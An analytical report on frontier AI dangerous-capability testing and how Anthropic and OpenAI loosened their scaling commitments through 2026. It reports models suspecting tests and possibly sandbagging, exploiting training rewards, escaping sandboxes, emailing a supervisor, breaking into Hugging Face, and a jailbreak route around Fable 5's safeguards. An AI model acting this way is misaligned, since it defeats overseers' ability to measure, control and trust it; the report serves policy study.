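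Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the results of a test in which teams of experts used the model on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

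Even so, no report on this or any earlier model had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5.2 has poor judgement, though it is very good at searching the literature and at computation. It cites papers that are only loosely relevant, overrates the novelty of small changes to existing work, and misjudges which technical details matter. A team using it can therefore produce a lot quickly without having a workable plan.

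The low feasibility scores are the best evidence that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The time savings are weaker evidence of how much the model helped, because they rest on what graders and participants thought would have happened without it. A comparison group would have measured this directly. The teams also reported problems with the software and tools, some of which may have been unrelated to the model's ability. The scores might have been higher without these problems, but it is unknown by how much.

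Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear which higher number would have changed its decision. If the next model scores 4 out of 10 for feasibility, an outsider will not know whether that counts as a warning or as another small improvement. He also doubts that this method would show in advance when someone will find a way round the models' weaknesses.

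### A break-in with 32 steps

In cybersecurity, the tests have produced clearer evidence of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

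A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the model had become twice as good. The 95 percent intervals for the true success rates overlap widely, running from about 7 to 65 percent for the earlier version, which succeeded 3 times in 10, and from about 26 to 88 percent for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would get at least 6 of those successes by chance about 18 percent of the time.

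The April result was already enough for a gate that depends only on whether a model can carry out such an attack at all. The larger sample would matter for measuring how reliable the attack is, or how much it improved in a month.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The April version of the model could not complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the parts of the range that involve ordinary IT. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so a conclusion in April that the model lacked the ability would have needed revising within weeks. The result also strengthens the evidence from the first range that the newer version is a real improvement.

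The successes are also limited evidence, because in both ranges the model started with access to the network and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model's results were still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might get further.

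### When models reach the top of the scale

A test saturates when models score so well that their scores no longer distinguish them or show how much further their ability extends. If the test was meant to rule out a danger, the developer also loses its main evidence against that danger and must find other evidence.

AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has reached this point. Before April 2025 no model could complete its expert-level challenges, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. AISI also uses the set to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, and each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI has timed experts on over a third of the set but has few such timings for those six tasks,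 so the human baseline is weakest at the task lengths that the best models can now complete.

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of these tasks, one-fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without the cap, success rates are too high for the calculation to work. With it, AISI can compare models from different years, but the results understate what the newest can do. A capped test is reasonable for measuring a trend but would be a poor basis for a gate, which has to reflect the model's best performance.

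Company tests are running into the same problem. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 has nearly saturated ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's cyber tests. On another, ExploitGym, the model solved 341 of 869 problems, or 39 percent. Some of those problems have no solution, so the score doesn't show how close the model is to the highest achievable score.

When benchmark scores can no longer rule out a threshold, developers rely on judgement. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule out the next threshold for automated AI research, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them in February 2026. Anthropic then ruled out the threshold mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of its own employees. Such judgements can consider far more than a benchmark does and may well be right, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

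Pass marks would be easier to enforce if all companies used the same test, but so far they often do not. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3 percent for that model and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes in a footnote that each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. The scores therefore do not show which model is more dangerous, and a regulator could not set one limit for both.

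### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere. But in the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that advanced models could "conceal or manipulate information", according to *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A model can deliberately behave differently for its testers only if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

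Mythos 5.2 shows more evaluation awareness than its predecessors. In Anthropic's behaviour audits, an automated investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a second system scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that a belief about being tested appears to have shaped something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic accepts this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

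cheema argues that the more important number is missing. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that notices the test and acts exactly as it otherwise would does no harm to the result. One that behaves better because it feels watched makes the result worthless as a forecast.

Another of Anthropic's tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The company put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score, 36 and 35 percent, but their escape rates differ more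 than sixfold, so awareness of being tested, at least as Anthropic measures it, probably does not explain most of the newer models' improvement. The comparison is crude, because the two measures come from different tests and a model may recognise one kind of test more easily than another.

Evaluation awareness threatens tests of ability differently, because a model that suspects it is being tested could fail on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it could make a dangerous model look safe. A model cannot fake a successful attack on a network, so AISI's positive results stand whatever the model suspected. Signs of deliberate failure would cast doubt on the low feasibility scores in biology, but Anthropic's description of the model's mistakes reads more like ordinary bad judgement.

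A more direct check is to suppress the model's internal signals associated with being tested. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6, repeating some of its audits and a test of biological knowledge. Any change in the results gives an estimate of how much the model's suspicion of being tested affected them, provided that the suppression works and damages nothing else. This is close to the measurement that cheema wants for Mythos 5.2.

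### How developers answer these doubts

Developers do not claim that their tests are conclusive, but they say they can act before they are certain, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic gives models expanded biological safeguards based on what the models might be able to do. For Opus 5.5, it also set a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions.

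Precaution of this kind makes a weak test much less dangerous, because a doubtful result leads to protection. It also restricts some legitimate users. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and scientists who need them must apply for access to Mythos. Precaution is easiest when the safeguards already exist, as at CB-1, where a company can switch on filters it has built and keep selling the model. Assuming that a model has reached CB-2 could mean a long delay, so the company has far more reason to conclude that it has not, and that decision still depends on evidence that the model lacks the capability.

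The developers' second answer is that no single test decides the matter. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic supplements its formal tests of Mythos 5.2 with monitoring during training, reviews of how the model behaves inside the company, outside testing, and research into the model's internal workings. This helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. If three independent checks would each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. If the checks can all fail for the same reason, such as an elicitation trick that nobody has thought of, they could all miss it as often as 20 percent of the time. Months of ordinary work may still expose a dangerous model that recognises formal tests, so the records of internal use are probably the most valuable addition. But to collect those records, the company has to use the model before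 knowing how dangerous it is.

The third answer is to let outsiders test the models. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, though whether such bodies can demand access depends on each country's law. Outsiders have less reason to want a particular result, and AISI's cyber results are more informative than most company benchmarks because it published the design, the number of attempts and the weaknesses of its tests. However, outsiders have limited access and time. Mowshowitz suspects that METR could run only a few tests on Mythos 5.2. METR also examined an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so its results probably overstated the risk. AISI's April tests of Mythos Preview had the opposite problem, because the version it tested did worse on both ranges than the one it received a few weeks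 later.

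## Why did companies weaken their own commitments?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, alone if necessary, when its safeguards fell behind its models. One reason it gave was that its tests were inconclusive. Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but that passing did not show the risk was high either. It also cited the political climate and the difficulty of meeting its strictest standards without help. The company had been loosening its policy in smaller ways since 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did.

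### The first retreats

In October 2024 Anthropic reported on its compliance with the first version of its policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, omitted some basic elicitation techniques and, in one field, not designed its tests around the sixfold safety buffer. The company thought these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The buffer matters more than the delay, because Anthropic had promised something its evaluation methods could not deliver.

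On 31 March 2025 Anthropic also withdrew a 2023 promise about the next safety level. It had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next danger looked like before it got there. In the changelog of version 2.1, Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels and that keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". It committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

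Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. By then its policy named the abilities that would call for stronger protection, but it lacked the warning-sign tests that Anthropic had also promised in 2023. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic broke no rule in force that May. But the summary on its page of policy versions didn't mention that the original promise was gone, so anyone hoping to hold the company to it would have had to learn this from the changelog or a marked-up PDF.

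Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard that month. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a capable government had recruited or coerced. From 14 May it also excluded all other state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unfiltered model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. It added that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument is plausible, but a single insider who stole the weights and published them would also give everyone an unfiltered model.

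Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and later led its rewriting. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls some confusion about this standard. Some staff believed that even skilled technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. The amendment brought the rule closer to what Anthropic could achieve before the launch.

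### The exception for careless rivals

From the start, developers discussed lowering their safeguards in response to a rival. In its 2023 post introducing scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried every other way to prevent that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

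Anthropic's first policy had a stricter condition for loosening its restrictions, an emergency such as a rogue state's AI development threatening imminent catastrophe. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might relax its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept the footnote in 2025, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

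OpenAI added its own exception to its framework in April 2025. It is stricter than Anthropic's footnote. It applies only after a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast, and it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival.

There is a sensible case for a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. If anyone can already get a dangerous capability from one company, a second company that withholds it inconveniences its customers and protects hardly anybody. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, and it gives the others an excuse in advance for lowering theirs.

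### What Anthropic put in place of the promise

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In the version before that, the company said it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a new model needed that standard and it was not in place. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework". The company sets out the measures it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

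The policy therefore has two lists of safeguards, one for Anthropic and one for the industry. For models that could help expert teams make novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers its recommendations. It thinks the industry should be able to show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak a model or steal its weights, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. So Anthropic's plan may fall short of what the company itself thinks safety requires. The company also dropped cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons from the dangers the policy covers, although OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyber capabilities later that year.

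Three new instruments accompany the lists. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic can change these goals, but it says it will try not to lower one just because it is falling short. By April 2026 it had met two of them. One was to start a set of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

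Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and must distinguish absolute risk (the danger across the industry if all developers had similar models and practices) from marginal risk (the danger Anthropic adds to what its rivals already cause). If Anthropic judges the absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This keeps parts of METR's original exception, because Anthropic has to admit that its models are dangerous even when it blames the situation across the industry.

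Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) with the new policy. It rated the risk of automated AI research as very low, the risks of sabotage by its models and of known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk of novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier allowed it to do useful things, an argument that almost any successful company could make.

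The third instrument is outside review. Version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a model above the policy's AI research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. No model met the first condition in February 2026, though Anthropic had begun pilots. Reviewers must have no financial stake in the company. They receive an almost complete copy of the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, and a critical review does not oblige them to change course.

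In the second of his two newsletter posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts the lack of any gate before release among the policy's worst faults. He also reports Karnofsky's answer that people write more candidly when a bad finding will not automatically stop a launch. This is probably true, and it may make the reports more informative, but without an automatic stop they are less effective as a brake on AI development.

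### The duties that remain

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Its commitments to delay are now in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to "highly capable" models. In February 2026, that meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty | Must it delay? |
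|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available to Anthropic at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
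| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | None specified | No |

The last row, which Mowshowitz thinks describes the most likely situation, is missing from Anthropic's own table. Under the 2024 policy, doubt about a model was a reason for caution. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work, so doubt about competitors now favours going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

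Some procedural duties also survived. Anthropic must keep a channel for staff to report breaches, commission a review of its compliance about once a year, and get the board's approval for policy changes after consulting the Trust. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Trust must now approve the Risk Report, whereas before they only had to receive the company's decisions. But Anthropic no longer promises to publish an amendment before it takes effect, and may publish it on the same day.

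Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 2026, strengthening it in some places and loosening it in others. In April it added that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In May it narrowed its description of novel weapons to more closely match the threat it had in mind. It has also reworded the AI research threshold twice.

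The July revision, version 3.4, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also changes who is promised the full report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the material is too sensitive to circulate in a growing company. That concern is reasonable, but the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

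### When does pausing alone lower the risk?

Anthropic's central argument in version 3.0 is that the world may become less safe if one developer pauses while others carry on. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

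Two imaginary companies are enough to show when the argument works. Company A is careful and company B less so. Over the next year, A's models have a probability *a* of causing a catastrophe if A carries on, and a lower probability *a*′ if it pauses to improve its safeguards. B carries on either way. But A's pause increases the risk from B by *d*, because B gains customers, staff and influence. Small probabilities roughly add up, so A's pause lowers the total risk if

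*a* − *a*′ > *d*.

Suppose the risk from A is 1 percent without a pause (*a*) and 0.2 percent with one (*a*′), and the risk from B is 3 percent. If A's pause raises the risk from B to 3.5 percent, the total falls from 4 percent to 3.7 percent, and A should pause. If it raises the risk from B to 4 percent, the total rises to 4.2 percent, and pausing makes things worse.

The inequality does not include B's original 3 percent. However reckless B is, that gives A no reason to carry on unless A's pause would make B more reckless. The case for continuing therefore depends on *d*, which Anthropic does not estimate in version 3.0.

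If B is a year behind and A pauses for three months, A is still ahead and *d* is close to zero. This is the case in which Anthropic has kept its duty to delay. If the two are level and the pause lasts for years, *d* could easily exceed any risk that A removes. *d* also depends on the kind of danger. An attacker whom A turns away may go to B, in which case *d* cancels most of A's reduction in risk and the pause achieves little. But if the danger is that A's own model will sabotage A's research, pausing removes that risk without moving it elsewhere. *d* can even be negative, if B relaxes once A is no longer chasing it or if the pause persuades a government to act.

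People inside Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached its highest thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could have met that standard in time only by halting development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also doubts that the example would have persuaded anyone, because he expects most people to treat a pause by one company as a false alarm as long as the evidence is ambiguous.

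Anthropic's experience with biology supports his point that evidence of risk can be ambiguous. In May 2025 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME*, as quoted in Obsolete, that someone might be able to use Claude Opus 4 to try to synthesise something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had stopped work in May 2025 to raise the alarm, it would have had little evidence to show a sceptical government.

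This is a strong case against promising a pause of several years, but a much weaker one against promising a short pause, which would use up little of a company's lead. Anthropic could have retained a limited commitment, such as a promise to pause for 90 days whatever its rivals did, but it did not. Karnofsky allows that pausing alone might one day be the best way to warn others of the danger, and objects only to committing to it in advance.

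Karnofsky and his employer, Anthropic, also describe the problem differently. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which each company's restraint is worth more if the others join in. If B also paused in the example above, and its risk fell from 3 percent to 0.6 percent, the total would drop to 0.8 percent. A promise to match careful competitors could help bring that about. Karnofsky does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and does not find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have to act on its promise to match its competitors.

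### What the old promises had been good for

Mowshowitz is concerned more with trust than with whether Anthropic should pause. He argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) that the company broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another later. He doesn't want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change before the old rules became inconvenient. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having published it.

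Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if rivals made none. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He writes that he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy if he had expected people to treat every loosening as dishonourable.

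The reservation in the 2024 footnote covers less than he suggests, because it applied only when another developer was passing a threshold unsafely. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may pass a threshold first, provided it lacks clear evidence of a lead. Even a careful reader of the footnote would not have expected that.

The old policy had done some good where its demands were achievable. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. That work needed many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and the policy gave them a clear company goal. ASL-4 didn't provide the same focus. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon. Karnofsky also felt that the company's risk assessments had come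 under "distortive pressure". This is plausible because everyone involved has a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold if that finding triggers a duty nobody can meet.

GovAI, an AI governance research institute, sides with Anthropic on balance in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI adds that the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and on the reaction of other companies, 11 of which had adopted similar frameworks. The broken promise may do the most harm by affecting that reaction, because Anthropic now relies on conditional promises to do what competitors do, and these influence competitors only if the competitors believe them.

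### Washington and the investors

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible" and thinks it will likely require help from the national security community. By February 2026, in Anthropic's view, policymakers had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

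That also removed the value of the 2024 exception, under which Anthropic would lower its safeguards and press Washington to regulate. But Karnofsky says the lack of regulation was not new and did not prompt the rewrite. Politics probably explains why the promise had become so hard to keep better than it explains when Anthropic withdrew it. The company has also adopted some of Washington's concern. In its Roadmap, it aims for policies that avoid "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies".

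New state laws may also have encouraged companies to weaken their commitments. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic chose to write goals instead of commitments so that it could not violate those laws. He offers no evidence, but a company's lawyers would prefer a goal to a promise that a regulator might enforce. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

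Commercial pressure is harder to document. Anthropic does not mention investors in its announcement of version 3.0, but it acknowledges in the policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Obsolete reports that an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted in February 2024 that voluntary restraint would work only until companies came close to human-level AI, when competition would take over. It also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

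A company that raises money on the promise of growth commits much of it to chips and staff before the revenue arrives, so a long pause becomes more expensive with every funding round. Anthropic addressed this problem in 2023 by promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy omits both that promise and a 2025 commitment to prepare procedures for pausing training. Mowshowitz worries that the company will therefore not be ready to pause even if it wants to.

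Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 also gave it public shareholders to satisfy. The listing came at least four months after all the changes described here, so only the plan to list could have influenced them. The listing did not stop the company from announcing on November 30 that it would delay the start of its next training run.

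## When did a gate actually hold a model back?

In eleven cases, somebody held back a frontier model or part of the work on one. The most recent case includes Anthropic's decision to start its next training run late. A written threshold was the main cause in three cases, and of those, only OpenAI's work on Astra is known to have slowed as a result. Most of the others followed an accident in testing or a choice that no written rule clearly required. In the June 2026 case, the US government forced the decision.

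| Date | Developer and model | What it held back | How long | Stated reason | Did the written framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Answers useful for weapons of mass destruction | No known delay to release | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards | Yes |
| **July 2025** | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Answers useful for biological and chemical weapons | No known delay to release | Precautionary "High" rating | Yes, once OpenAI had applied the rating |
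| **April 2026** | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Nine weeks until the first public model of its class | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Apparently not |
| **June 2026** | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All access | 18 days until the order ended | US government order | No |
| **July–August 2026** | OpenAI, latest models meant for release | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face | Not clearly |
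| **August 2026** | OpenAI, Astra | Many training and testing jobs; the largest planned run | Largest run until 28 August, other work in stages | Possible "Critical" cyber rating, and the break-in | Largely yes |
| **August 2026** | Anthropic, unreleased models | Cyber tests; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some training | Models broke into real systems during tests | Apparently not |
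| **September 2026** | OpenAI, most capable models | Training and internal use | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Unclear |
| **September 2026** | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | Unclear |
| **November 2026** | Anthropic, next model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Weight security and alignment | No |
| **November 2026** | Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Until they meet Anthropic's standards | Inadequate safeguards | Unclear |

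The table can include only what companies have disclosed, sometimes months afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, revealed that in February the company had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it trains its models on, for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This may well have slowed Anthropic more than some of the pauses that made headlines.

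### When a threshold did the work

*Obsolete* reports, citing Jared Kaplan, that in Anthropic's internal tests Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold, but its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards in cases of doubt, so it released the model with them. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI lacked firm evidence that the model could help a novice make such a weapon, but it applied the High rating and the safeguards that go with it.

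In both cases the threshold changed what users could get from the model but is not known to have delayed its release. The companies had built the filters in advance, so neither case is evidence that a company would accept a long delay because its own policy called for one.

Astra was a harder test, because a Critical rating restricts development as well as release. After OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that rating, it required its strictest security for all work on Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that "a significant number" of Astra jobs were still on hold until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on 3 September,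 27 days after the first announcement.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's allocation of GPUs (the chips that train and run its models) to Astra-class models fell by about 59 percent in the week after the restrictions. Its allocation to other models rose by about 17 percent, which made up for most of the fall.

These figures put a limit on how much computing work OpenAI lost overall. If Astra-class models had previously used a share *s* of the chips, the total fell by

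0.59*s* − 0.17(1 − *s*).

If "most" means more than half, the second term must be larger than half of the first. That requires *s* to be below about 37 percent, and at that share the total falls by about 11 percent. So OpenAI cut back sharply on its most dangerous models for at least a week, but kept at least 89 percent of its previous allocation in use. How much this slowed its progress depends on what OpenAI used the other models' extra chips for, which may have included research that also helped Astra's successors.

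OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both the possible Critical rating and the break-in at Hugging Face, and it had already begun tightening security after the break-in. Without the break-in, the same rating might have led to weaker restrictions.

### A release that waited for its safeguards

The longest completed delay to a release involved cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping cyberattacks from its policy, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release. The Next Web reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in internal tests, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. An early version had also escaped from an isolated test environment and emailed the researcher supervising it.

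Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 vetted partners through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June. In the month before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It also made its classifiers stricter so that fewer harmful requests would get through, accepting that they would block many more harmless ones than in any earlier release.

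This is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work, but Anthropic appears to have acted by choice, since the danger it cited was no longer in its policy. The case supports the company's claim that it would sometimes hold back without a binding promise. It also shows that the dangers listed in the new policy poorly matched those the company was about to face.

The length of the delay depends on which start date is used. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post sharply critical of the company, quotes the remark. However, Mythos Preview was still in reinforcement learning at some point in February, and any release takes some preparation. Outsiders can date only the nine weeks between the announcement and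 the release of Fable 5.

### The order that suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut down both models for everyone.

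The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, attackers could already have done the same things with other products.

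The model had also passed the tests that Anthropic and its partners ran before release. According to Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards and had not found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous answers. The Amazon method was narrower, so it did not contradict that result. In effect, the department applied a stricter standard after the launch than the testers had used before it.

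On 26 June the department allowed a set of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

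This suspension is the only case in the table in which someone outside the developer could force it to stop. No company threshold was involved, and neither Anthropic nor the department presented the suspension as a way to give safety research more time. Ordinary users lost access to the model, but Anthropic remained free to train its successor.

### Pauses after models broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and shut down the system in which its models ran code during training. It resumed some of the work under tighter security, but paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

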